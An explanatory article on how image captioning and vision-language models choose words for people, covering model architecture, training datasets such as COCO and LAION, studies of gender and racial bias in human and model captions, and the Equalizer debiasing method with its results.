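# How image captioning models describe people, and what debiasing and fine-tuning change

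## How a captioning model turns a photograph of a person into words

An image captioning model, or captioner, is a program that writes descriptions of pictures. Older captioners did only this, writing one sentence per picture. Most current ones are vision-language models (VLMs), general systems that take images and text as input and write text. They describe a photograph when a user or another program prompts them to.

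A captioning model has to choose a noun for the person in a photograph. "A man", "a nurse", "an elderly woman" and "someone" may all fit the same picture, but each implies something different about the person. Researchers want to know where these words come from, how they vary with gender, race, occupation and looks, and where in the model the associations behind them are located. Engineers want to know whether altering the model's internal vectors, or training it further on chosen examples, changes the description that a reader receives. Bias is hard to measure in all this work because most scores need someone to have labelled the people in the photographs as, for example, "male" or "Black", which no one can simply read off a photograph.

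### One photograph, step by step

Take a photograph of a person in a kitchen, in an apron, with their back to the camera. A user uploads it and asks for a description. LLaVA, an open VLM that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, is a good model to follow because so many later ones copy its layout. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) sets out the path of an image through it:

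1. The software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches, a grid of 24 by 24. One patch might hold an apron string, another the corner of a stove.
2. A vision encoder turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers), one per patch. The patches exchange information inside the encoder, so the vector for the apron string also reflects the room around it.
3. A connector, which is a small network, converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words.
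4. The language model receives the 576 converted vectors and the user's request as one sequence. It then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word.

Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, name Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Molmo among the models built this way. Some newer models differ in their details. ZAYA1-VL-8B keeps roughly the original shape of the photograph and merges each block of four patches into one vector, and a few "native" models have no separate encoder. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out that the encoder, where there is one, determines what visual information the language model gets. The encoder therefore limits what every later step can do.

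The writing step is a matter of probabilities. For an answer made of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, Liu and colleagues' model computes

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{request}) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{request}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The model gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the image, the request and everything it has written so far. To use invented numbers, after writing "A" it might give "woman" a probability of 0.45, "person" 0.35 and "man" 0.15, with the remainder spread across "chef", "cook" and the rest of its vocabulary.

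Those numbers depend on both the image and the language model. The image shows the person's hair and build, but also the apron and the stove. The language model has learned from text which words tend to follow "A" in a description and which people tend to appear in sentences about kitchens. The formula does not separate these two influences. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) made this point about earlier captioners, whose gendered words could depend on a kitchen or a snowboard and hardly at all on the person, even though a kitchen is poor evidence of anyone's gender.

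*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) tests whether a word comes more from the photograph or from the model's language habits by changing the image in many ways and tracking the word's probability. If the probability hardly moves whatever the picture shows, the word depends more on language habits. According to the paper, simply removing the image and checking whether the probability drops is unreliable, because the probability can rise and then fall again as more of the picture is shown.

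The system then has to choose a token using these probabilities. If it always takes the most likely one, a hundred photographs with the probabilities above yield a hundred captions that begin "A woman", even though the model gave that word a probability below one half. If it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, about 45 of the captions begin that way. Always taking the most likely token can therefore turn a mild lean in the model into a uniform pattern in its captions, without any change to the model.

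Once the model generates "woman", that word becomes input for every later token, and "making dinner for her family" may become more likely relative to "working the evening shift". *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) describes this process, in which a language model begins with "A woman" and then reproduces a stereotype. The paper also describes a stereotype that enters through the vision component, where the system mentions a soccer ball only when it is next to someone who looks masculine.

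### CLIP, and the part of it that a captioner reads

The vision encoder often comes from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP is really two encoders, one for images and one for texts. Each turns its input into a vector, and the training compares the vectors by cosine similarity:

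$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In a batch of $N$ true pairs, training raises the similarity of those pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each batch had over a billion false pairs.

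CLIP matches images with text. Given the text "a photo of a chef" and a folder of photographs, it can rank the photographs by similarity to the text, but it does not generate text. Many studies of social bias in CLIP evaluate these rankings rather than written descriptions of people.

To compare an image with text, CLIP reduces the whole image to a single summary vector. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) explains that the training objective compares only this vector and its counterpart on the text side. The image encoder also outputs a vector for each patch of the image, but CLIP's matching doesn't use these. LLaVA-type captioners use the patch vectors instead of the summary vector. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) studied three VLMs built on the same frozen CLIP encoder, and all three used its 576 patch vectors. They don't use CLIP's text encoder, because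 they have their own language model.

A captioner that reads CLIP's patch vectors gets the same input as before if someone edits CLIP's text encoder, or edits the summary vector after the image encoder has produced it. Changing the image encoder's weights, however, can alter the patch vectors too.

A language model can also get different information from the summary vector than from the patches. Li and colleagues retrained a version of LLaVA-1.5 to read only the summary vector, then asked it to match pairs of photographs to their captions. The photographs in each pair differed in whether one object stood to the left or the right of another. The ordinary version matched both correctly 68.9% of the time and the summary-only version 8.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. Because the test covered object positions and was scored from the model's probability of answering "yes", it provides little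 direct evidence about words for people. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a finding about the summary vector also applies to the patches.

### What the parts learn from, and in what order

Training runs in stages, and each one can shift the probability of "woman" in the kitchen photograph.

Pretraining comes first. The vision encoder learns from web images and their accompanying text, while the language model learns separately from text alone. Developers then join the two. For this step in LLaVA, Liu and colleagues froze both and trained only the connector, using 595,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. That dataset takes its captions from alt text, the descriptions attached to images on web pages. Its makers replaced people's names with category words, so a named film star became "actor". Many of the captions of people used to train LLaVA's connector therefore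 contained category words instead of names.

The next stage is instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. Liu and colleagues used 158,000 of these examples. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the answers, including the long descriptions, from existing human captions and lists of object positions, without access to the pictures. If the human captions called somebody a man, GPT-4 could not check that, and anything it added about the person was a guess based on text.

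Many developers add preference training, in which people or a scoring model compare answers and the training makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind. Shapourian and colleagues list reinforcement learning of this general kind as the usual last stage, though they left it out of their own model. Anyone with access to the weights can then fine-tune the finished model for one task, such as writing product descriptions, on a smaller set of chosen examples.

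The human captions that GPT-4 worked from belong to COCO, a dataset used throughout the literature. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) report in *Microsoft COCO Captions* that it has just over a million captions, at least five for each image. The collectors found the photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, by searching for pairs of objects from a list of 80 types and for kinds of scene. Paid crowdworkers wrote the captions. They were told to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without using proper names or guessing what a person might say. The instructions did not mention gender, race or age, so whether and how workers described these depended on their own habits.

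Captioners from before the VLM period were trained almost entirely on COCO. The one that Burns and colleagues started from passed the photograph through Inception v3, an image-recognition network, and used the result to set the starting state of an LSTM, a network that produces a sequence step by step. The LSTM then wrote one short sentence, choosing each word from a probability distribution, as a VLM does. It learned those probabilities from sentences that crowdworkers wrote about Flickr photographs. In the subset that Burns and colleagues used, pictures with "man" in the captions outnumbered pictures with "woman" by about three to one. Current VLMs are trained on far more text and write far longer answers. Results from the older systems are a reason to look for the same faults in newer ones, but they are weak evidence of how large those faults are now.

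### Three things called bias

Wang, Barocas and colleagues criticize captioning research for not defining "bias" precisely enough. The criticism is fair, because the word covers at least three different faults.

One kind of bias is that captions are less accurate for pictures of some groups than for others. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) call this demographic disparity. For example, a captioner is biased in this sense if it names a cook's utensils correctly when the cook has light skin but gets them wrong when the cook has dark skin, even if it never mentions the cook's skin.

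Another is unwarranted association, where words are associated with a group without anything in the picture to justify them. Ramos and colleagues use the term "spurious correlations". "Woman" for the figure in the apron is an example if the model based the word on the kitchen. So is "nurse" for a woman in scrubs if the model would have called a man in the same scrubs a "doctor".

The remaining fault is harmful portrayal, which can occur even when a caption is accurate. Wang, Barocas and colleagues define representational harms as those that arise when a system portrays some social groups less favourably than others and so affects what people believe about them. These harms include stereotyping, demeaning, erasing, and imposing an identity on people who had no say in it. The caption "An overweight woman in an apron" might be accurate, but the captioner still does harm if it describes women's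 bodies and not men's.

A captioning model can have one of these faults without the others, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a model that writes "person" for everybody no longer uses gendered nouns, but it may still describe some people's surroundings less accurately or leave out something the person in the picture would have wanted mentioned.

### Where the descriptions go

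How much a given fault matters depends on who or what reads the description.

Captioning research mentions blind and low-vision readers more than any others. They use captions as alt text on web pages and, increasingly, in phone applications that describe whatever the camera sees. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an application built on GPT-4o. Its descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 for an older captioner in the team's previous study. But 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong, often in ways that were hard to notice, such as giving a medicine dose as 200 mg instead of 100. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which blind participants caught only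 half of an object recogniser's mistakes with food items. Confident false details are the main worry, because a blind reader can't tell from the wording whether "a woman" is a guess. Omissions also matter, though what blind readers want to hear about people is a separate question.

In image search, another program usually reads the captions. *Improving Pinterest Search Relevance Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system that feeds machine-written captions, along with titles and other text, into a model that assesses whether a picture suits a query. Some of this work no longer needs a caption. In *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search*, Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2026) found that a vision-language model (VLM) given the picture itself matched human relevance ratings 82.9% of the time, against 80.8% for a text-only model given captions.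 Generated text remains in use elsewhere on Pinterest. *Scaling Taxonomy-Free Image Labeling with Generative AI* (2026) describes a service that attaches short VLM-written phrases to images in visual search. A single wrong word does little harm in search, but a consistent pattern does more, since if captions say "doctor" mostly for men, a search for doctors that relies on them will return mostly men.

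Descriptions also serve as training data. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generators, reports that the industry now routinely uses VLMs to rewrite training captions, because web captions are short and noisy. The open image generator in *i1* (2026) trained on captions from Qwen3-VL and did better with several per picture. Its developers had to crop each picture before captioning it, because otherwise the caption could mention objects that the crop had removed. A caption that says "woman" when the picture doesn't support it creates the same kind of mismatch between words and image, but cropping does not fix it. The generator then learns to associate aprons and kitchens with women. A guess about the cook's gender can also pass from one captioner to another because, as Shapourian and colleagues note, many open VLMs rely heavily on synthetic data from closed ones.

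## What human captions say about people, and whose race gets mentioned

Captioning models learn how to refer to people from captions written by people, and many of those captions contain guesses. Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, examined COCO's training captions and found many that state a gender that can't be determined from the photograph. Three of the five people who described a blurred rider doing a wheelie on a motorcycle wrote "man". Three of the five who described a figure under a red umbrella by the sea wrote "woman". For a distant snowboarder, two used a female word, two used a male word, and one used the gender-neutral "snowboarder".

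Cases like the snowboarder are easy to count because the writers contradict each other. Bhargava's counts add up to 615 photographs of a single person in which at least one writer used a male word and another a female one. Cases like the motorcyclist can't be counted this way, because writers who share a stereotype agree, and their captions look the same as if they had all seen the person clearly. So 615 is probably far below the number of photographs with a guessed gender.

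In 77 photographs, four writers used a female word and one used a male word, while in 47, four used a male word and one used a female word. All five captions were male for 5,058 photographs and female for 3,012. Relative to those totals, and assuming the majority was right each time, writers mistook women for men nearly three times as often as they mistook men for women. They were also more likely to use a neutral word, such as "person", for a man. When four writers used a male word and nobody used a female one, the fifth chose a neutral word for 39% of the photographs, compared with 31% in the equivalent case for women.

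### Markedness

Linguists use the term "markedness" for the asymmetry between an ordinary form, such as "lion", and a marked form that carries something extra, such as "lioness". A caption writer who marks race for Asian men ("an Asian man") but not for white men ("a man") is treating white as the default. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) traces the idea from the study of speech sounds to social categories, where the dominant group tends to need no label.

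Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, found that writers mentioned race more often when describing photographs of Asian and Black babies than of white babies. Flickr30K has over 30,000 photographs with five crowdsourced descriptions each, and 697 of the photographs had a description containing "baby". Van Miltenburg sorted these by hand and found 504 white, 66 Asian and 36 Black babies. Writers had used a racial word for 5 of the white babies (roughly 1%), 3 of the Asian babies (roughly 5%) and 4 of the Black babies (roughly 11%). The counts are tiny, and the search covered only a handful of phrases such as "Asian baby", so it may have missed some mentions of race.

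When writers did mention ethnicity, they often went beyond what they could see. Van Miltenburg found that they described dark-skinned people as African-American whether or not the photograph came from the United States, and people who looked Asian as Chinese or Japanese. Writers also guessed at people's jobs. One described a photograph of a blond woman facing a bald man with folded arms as a worker "being scolded by her boss".

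Photographs from Flickr differ in much more than the people in them, so something in the setting might have prompted the racial words. Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, ruled that out with 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. Everyone in them wears the same grey T-shirt in front of the same white background, with a neutral expression, and has stated their own race and gender. Crowdworkers in India and the United States gave ten short tags for each portrait. The American workers included at least one tag about race, nationality or religion in these shares of their descriptions:

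| Person in the portrait | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 62% | 58% |
| Black | 40% | 42% |
| Latina/Latino | 39% | 31% |
| White | 28% | 39% |

Otterbacher and colleagues conclude that workers treat white people as the default and label everyone else by race. Their results support this well for Asian people but much less well for other groups. Compared with white men, the odds of a racial tag were 2.4 times as high for Asian men, 3.3 times as high for Asian women and 1.5 times as high for Black men, but there was no significant difference for Black women or for Latino people of either gender. Indian workers also mentioned race most often for Asian people (in 62% of descriptions of women and 51% of men), compared with about 30% for white people. Few of these workers were presumably white, so the lower rate for white people is hard to explain by saying that people simply leave out whatever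 they share with the person in the picture.

The order of the tags matters more for captions, because a one-sentence caption has room for only the first few things its writer thinks worth saying. Workers with ten spaces to fill eventually write "white" fairly often. In the first space, American workers put a racial tag for 15% of Asian men and 12% of Asian women, compared with 5% of white men and 2% of white women. Captions are therefore likely to show a bigger relative gap between Asian and white people than long lists of tags do.

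### From photographs to captions in COCO

Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, examined differences by skin colour in COCO's photographs, its human captions and captions by six models. They began with the 40,504 photographs in the 2014 validation set and kept everyone whose bounding box covered at least 5,500 pixels, which left 28,315 people in 15,762 photographs. Crowdworkers saw each photograph with a box around one person. They chose male or female, and a skin type from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest) on the Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology, and could also answer "unsure". Three workers judged each person, and the majority answer became the label. The team then merged types 1 to 3 into "lighter" and 4 to 6 into "darker".

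The labels record what the workers perceived. Most of the workers were white (77.1%) and most were men (63.2%), but workers of different races disagreed about skin colour no more than workers of the same race did. Skin colour is also an imperfect stand-in for race. Many East Asian people would count as lighter-skinned, so the comparison may group them with white people, even though they belong to the group whose race Otterbacher's workers mentioned most often.

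COCO is heavily skewed toward men and lighter-skinned people. Of the people labelled, 47.4% were marked as male and 23.7% as female, with most of the rest "unsure". For skin colour, 61.0% were marked as lighter and 8.1% as darker. The largest person was labelled a darker-skinned woman in only 226 of the 15,762 photographs.

The new labels also suggest that caption writers were rarely plainly wrong about gender, but were often more definite than the photograph allowed. An earlier project had assigned a gender to 5,413 of the photographs by searching their captions for "man" or "woman". Zhao and colleagues agreed with 66.3% of those assignments and contradicted 1.4%. They could not reliably assign a single gender to the remaining 32.3%, for example because the person was too small to judge or the photograph showed several people of different genders.

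Human captioners rarely mentioned race. The team estimate that they did so 0.54% of the time for people who looked Black and 0.03% of the time for people who looked white. More than a quarter of the captions that mentioned whiteness also mentioned someone of another race, as in "the white woman and Black woman". The ratio of 18 to 1 is striking but concerns very few captions. COCO's writers nearly always left race out, while workers who had to supply ten tags mentioned it in about two out of five descriptions, so how often people mention race evidently depends heavily on the task.

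Of the six captioners, all trained on COCO, five never used a racial word. The sixth, called Transformer, used racial words in 2 captions and cultural words in 12. In 10 of these 14 cases, none of the human captions for the photograph contained such a word, and the examples include "Indian" and "Mexican" for people who were neither. The team doubt that rarity alone explains why the other models avoided these words. "Japanese" appears 69 times in the training captions, but one of those models, AoANet, never used it. AoANet did use "uncooked" twice and "soaked" six times, although both were about as rare in the training captions, but a difference between zero and two uses is weak evidence.

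Differences in the rest of the wording could come from differences in the photographs. Lighter-skinned people appeared more often with indoor objects such as sinks and potted plants, and darker-skinned people more often outdoors. So the team masked the people out of every photograph, paired each photograph of a darker-skinned person with the photograph of a lighter-skinned person whose remaining scene was most similar, and kept the closest 40% of pairs, 876 photographs in all. A classifier given only the masked scenes could not tell the two groups apart. If a classifier given only the captions can, then writers or models are wording similar scenes differently.

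In the table, CIDEr measures how closely a caption resembles the human captions for the same picture. The team calculated it on the full set of photographs. Sentiment is the score from a word-based tool that rates text from −1 to 1, multiplied here by 100. The last two columns show how well a classifier could predict the person's skin colour group from the overall meaning of the captions or from 100 common words, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The models' margins are 95% confidence intervals over five training runs.

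| Captions by | CIDEr, lighter minus darker | Sentiment, lighter minus darker | Group from meaning | Group from word choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 1.5 | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| FC (older) | −0.8 ± 1.8 | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 55.8 ± 5.7 | 65.9 ± 4.2 |
| Att2in (older) | 2.7 ± 0.7 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 55.3 ± 2.5 | 62.8 ± 1.5 |
| DiscCap (older) | 0.6 ± 0.7 | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 52.2 ± 2.8 | 63.0 ± 3.2 |
| Transformer (newer) | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 54.2 ± 3.1 | 66.0 ± 1.4 |
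| AoANet (newer) | 1.9 ± 1.6 | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 56.3 ± 3.0 | 68.0 ± 1.8 |
| Oscar (newer) | 3.0 ± 1.1 | 0.6 ± 0.6 | 54.0 ± 2.6 | 64.4 ± 2.8 |

Four of the six models had slightly higher CIDEr scores for images of lighter-skinned people, by 2 or 3 points on scores above 90. There was no gap on SPICE, which measures whether a caption gets the objects, their attributes and their relations right. The models apparently identified what was in the photographs equally well for both groups, but their wording was closer to the human captions when the person had lighter skin.

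People wrote slightly more positive captions for lighter-skinned people (sentiment scores of 0.073 against 0.059 on the tool's original scale, a statistically significant difference). The models' captions had little sentiment of any kind, so they did not amplify this difference. They also lost most of the difference in meaning but kept the difference in word choice, some of which looks trivial. For example, in AoANet's captions of similar-looking pictures, "road" was a better sign of a darker-skinned person than "street" was.

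These figures do not support the team's conclusion that bias was growing as captioners became more advanced. Word choice revealed skin colour about as much in captions from FC, one of the older models, as in those from Transformer, and slightly less in those from Oscar, which had the broadest training, than in FC's. Only AoANet's figure stands out, and its interval overlaps FC's. All six models are now several generations old, so the results are best treated as historical.

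### Alt text and other words from the web

COCO's captions came from paid writers who were given instructions, but much of the text newer models learn from is alt text. One source is Conceptual Captions, which supplied the image-text pairs for training LLaVA's connector. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers labeled 35,347 people in 18,889 of its pictures, creating a set of annotations called PHASE. They recorded perceived age, gender, skin tone, ethnicity, emotion and activity. For the first four, they saw only a crop of the person, so that the surroundings could not influence them. The workers agreed almost perfectly on gender (a kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement) but much less on ethnicity (0.41) and on the six skin types (0.24).

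PHASE, a web dataset, and COCO are both badly skewed towards men and people with lighter skin. In PHASE, 63.6% of the people are men and 35.1% women, and 79.7% have lighter skin and 15.7% darker. PHASE has 1.8 men for every woman, compared with 2.0 in COCO, and 5.1 lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned one, compared with 7.5 in COCO. Garcia and colleagues conclude from the wider percentage-point gaps in PHASE that it is more unbalanced than COCO, but those gaps are wider largely because its annotators left fewer people unlabelled. The comparison therefore does not show that moving to web data made the skew worse.

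Garcia and colleagues then ran two captioners trained on Conceptual Captions, OFA and ClipCap, on the PHASE pictures. The models did not name skin tone, but a classifier that read only their captions could tell lighter from darker skin 60.6% of the time for OFA and 68.0% for ClipCap, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was about the same with human captions, at 62% to 63%. The margins of error are around 5 or 6 points. A captioner can therefore describe the two groups in noticeably different words without mentioning skin colour, though some of that may come from real differences between the pictures.

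At a far larger scale, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled nearly 200 million people in a public dataset of 400 million web images with their alt text. After a detector found the people, three vision-language models labelled samples of them for perceived gender and race. The team then trained classifiers on the cases where the models agreed, and used them to label everyone else. On 648 test images, the race classifier agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (kappas of 0.64 and 0.65), so its labels are roughly as reliable, and as subjective, as one person's opinion.

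About 42% of the people looked male and 35% female. The classifier judged race "unclear" for more than half. Among the rest, white people were the largest group, about four times as numerous as Black people, the next largest. Girrbach and colleagues pulled out every image whose alt text contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the dataset. The share of the crime-related images was higher than the share of the dataset by 57% for men, 51% for Black people and 206% for Middle Eastern people, and 22% lower for both white and East Asian people.

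The Middle Eastern figure needs some caution because of how the team trained the race classifier. They first gathered images whose alt text contained words linked to each group, including names of countries. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise a type of photograph, such as news pictures from a war. If so, it would find more "Middle Eastern" people where crime words are common. Still, the figures show how a model could learn to associate a group with crime because its pictures often appear beside stories about crime, even if no caption writer states that association.

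Girrbach and colleagues also asked how well such pairings predict what a model learns. They took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word $c$ they found the images that had the word in their alt text and showed only women or only men, and calculated the proportion showing women. They then measured how far a CLIP model trained on the same dataset associates the word with women:

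$$d(c) = \frac{\bar{s}_F(c) - \bar{s}_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $\bar{s}_F(c)$ and $\bar{s}_M(c)$ are the word's average cosine similarities to a set of pictures of women and a set of pictures of men, and $\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation of its similarity across both sets. So $d(c)$ is positive when CLIP places the word nearer to the pictures of women. A linear fit of $d(c)$ against the proportion in the data explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on which pictures stood for women and men. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data, a linear fit explained about 64%.

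These figures are high for such a crude predictor, and simple co-occurrence clearly explains much of which way each word leans. But they cannot show whether the model exaggerates the leanings in its data, because the line would fit just as well if the model doubled every one. The team also did not test a captioning model. The analysis of race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with pictures of non-white people.

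### When a caption leaves race out

CLIP's label rankings also show markedness. Wolfe and Caliskan gave it photographs of faces along with the label "a photo of a person" and seven others that named a race or ethnicity. CLIP ranked the plain label first for 47.9% of white people. For every other group the figure was under 17%, and for East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people it was under 1.5%. The plain label also ranked above the gender labels more often for men (26.7%) than for women (15.2%), and above the age labels far more often for people in their thirties (57.9%) than for those over 70 (6.7%). *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports a simpler comparison between "a photo of a person" and the same phrase with the person's race added. CLIP again ranked the plain label higher for white faces and the specific one higher for Black and Asian faces.

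In both tests, CLIP chose from a list. A VLM that writes its own description may behave quite differently, because its language model and later training also affect what it mentions. Girrbach and colleagues had InternVL3-8B, an open VLM from 2025, describe each of the people in LAION-400M. In the four captions they reproduce, the model mentions "long, straight black hair", "short dark hair", "dark, curly hair" and "traditional Middle Eastern attire", but never anyone's race. Four captions are too few to estimate a rate, but the team has released the full set, so other researchers could count how often the model mentions race and for whom.

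The team looked for topics that were unusually common in the captions for each group. These included ageing, pregnancy and flowers for white people, Islam and firearms for Middle Eastern men, and markets and fruit for Southeast Asian women. They take the generic topics for white people as a sign that the dataset treats white people as the default. The choice of photographs probably explains much of these differences, since a captioner shown a market should mention it. But a reader could often guess the person's ethnicity from such a caption even if it contains no racial words.

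A caption may leave out race because its writer or the model's developer decided that nobody should guess a stranger's race from a photograph. It may also do so because white is treated as the default, so that race is mentioned only when the person isn't white. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing how often race is mentioned for different groups. Discretion should make mentions equally rare for everyone, while a white default should make them rarest for white people. The human captions in COCO and Flickr30K fit a white default, as do CLIP's rankings.

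Five of the six captioners that Zhao and colleagues tested left race out for everybody. Nobody had trained them to do this, but a captioner that favours likely words tends to leave out rare ones, and racial words were rare in COCO. If a current VLM omits race equally for everybody, its developer could well have intended it. A test of equal omission would need to cover more than one kind of request, because how often people mentioned race varied greatly between short captions and lists of ten tags. It would also need to count Asian people separately, because people mention their race most often, and a comparison of lighter and darker skin could hide how the model describes them.

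Even if captions omit race equally for everyone, they may not seem neutral to every reader. Someone who has learned from other captions that writers mention race when a person isn't white may hear "a man" and picture a white man.

Researchers disagree about what to do with the human captions. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling caption writers not to label gender or mention race. Van Miltenburg argues against removing bias from the data because the data would then reflect less accurately how people describe pictures, and a system that interprets human descriptions needs to be able to infer that "baseball player" probably refers to a man. This is a good argument when the system is a search engine interpreting a user's query, but it is weak for a captioner, which would pass the assumption on to someone who may not be able to see the picture. A ban on mentioning race would also leave out information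 that some blind and low-vision people want in certain contexts.

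## How captioners choose words for gender

When the person in a photograph is hard to see, a captioner can choose between "man" and "woman" based on the rest of the picture. Snowboards in COCO appear mostly with men, so a snowboard raises the probability of "man" even without any evidence from the person's appearance.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 75% of the training photographs with a snowboard show a man, which makes the odds 3 to 1. A new photograph shows a small figure in a helmet and goggles, with long hair, and long hair is twice as common among the women in such pictures as among the men. Probability theory combines the two by multiplying:

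$$\frac{P(\text{man} \mid \text{picture})}{P(\text{woman} \mid \text{picture})} = \underbrace{\frac{3}{1}}_{\text{snowboard}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{2}}_{\text{long hair}} = \frac{3}{2}$$

The result is a 60% probability of "man", although the only evidence about the person suggests a woman. A captioner doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but training on such photographs pushes its word probabilities towards the same result.

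Given 100 photographs like this one, 60 of men and 40 of women, a captioner that always chooses the likeliest word writes "man" every time, as it did for the cook in the kitchen, and mislabels all 40 women. In a real collection, a few photographs would show the person clearly enough to outweigh the snowboard, so the share of captions saying "man" would be nearly 100%. If a clear view of the face made the evidence 50 to 1 in favour of a woman, the odds of "man" to "woman" would be 3 to 50, and the probability of "woman" would be 94%. Context therefore causes most of its errors where the evidence about the person is weak.

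Burns and colleagues found that an ordinary captioning model exaggerated the links between gender and certain objects in human captions. Of the human captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40% used a male word, compared with 81% of the model's. For umbrellas and female words, the figures were 40% for human captions and 64% for the model's.

### Wrong, unwarranted and withheld words

A gender word is wrong if it contradicts the person's gender or, in practice, the label a study gives them. It is unwarranted if the picture doesn't support it, even if it is right. For example, "man" is a guess for a snowboarder seen from behind in a helmet. A gender word is withheld if the picture supports one but the caption says "person".

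Whether omitting gender is a fault depends on the reader and on what one thinks a program should infer from a stranger's looks. But researchers need to count how often a captioner omits it, because one that writes "person" for everybody never gets a gender word wrong.

### Equalizer

Burns and colleagues built Equalizer by further training an existing captioner with two extra losses, which are numbers that training tries to reduce. They wanted the captioner to be cautious about gender when the person isn't visible and confident when the person is.

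The Appearance Confusion Loss uses copies of the training photographs in which a patch of average colour covers the person. Wherever the human caption has "man" or "woman", the loss is the gap between the probabilities of the two words:

$$\left| \, p(\text{woman} \mid \text{covered image}) - p(\text{man} \mid \text{covered image}) \, \right|$$

The gap is zero when the two words are equally likely, as they should be when only the snowboard is visible. The model trains on the other words in the caption as usual, so it still learns to write "snowboard".

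The Confident Loss uses the original photographs. Where the human caption has "woman", it is

$$\frac{p(\text{man} \mid \text{image})}{p(\text{woman} \mid \text{image}) + \epsilon}$$

and where the caption has "man", the two words swap places. (The tiny $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.) If the model gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, the loss is a low 0.4. The probability of "person" doesn't appear in the formula, so the model can learn to tell women from men without having to name a gender every time.

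The team tested Equalizer on COCO photographs whose human captions used "man" but never "woman", or the reverse. The main test set kept COCO's imbalance of about three men to every woman, and a second set had 500 of each. Equalizer's rate of wrong gender words on the main set was 7.0%, compared with 12.8% for the same captioner after ordinary training. On the balanced set, the rates were 8.1% and 19.3%. The table gives the main set's percentages for women and men separately.

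| Training | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 47.7 | 33.8 | 18.5 | 75.9 | 4.4 | 19.7 |
| Gender words weighted tenfold | 60.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 87.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Appearance Confusion Loss only | 46.0 | 24.8 | 29.1 | 61.1 | 3.5 | 35.4 |
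| Confident Loss only | 56.2 | 16.0 | 27.8 | 67.6 | 4.2 | 28.3 |
| Equalizer (both losses) | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

The ordinary captioner described a third of the women as men. Training on equal numbers of women and men hardly helped, probably because women still appeared with umbrellas and men with motorcycles. Giving gender words more weight produced more correct gender words, but it still left many wrong ones and nearly eliminated gender-neutral words.

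Equalizer wrote "person" or another neutral word much more often than the ordinary captioner, so some of its improvement comes from avoiding gendered words. For women, though, most of the improvement comes from fewer errors in the captions that did name a gender, where the share that got it wrong fell from 42% to 18%. For men, that share rose slightly, from 5% to 7%, and Equalizer named their gender correctly far less often than the ordinary captioner did.

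Some of the extra neutral words were probably improvements, since Zhao and colleagues could not confirm about a third of the gender labels taken from COCO's captions. Burns and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of most human writers for each photograph, counting "gender neutral" as a possible right answer. Equalizer was the most accurate on this measure, which suggests that it often used neutral words for photographs where people also avoided naming a gender.

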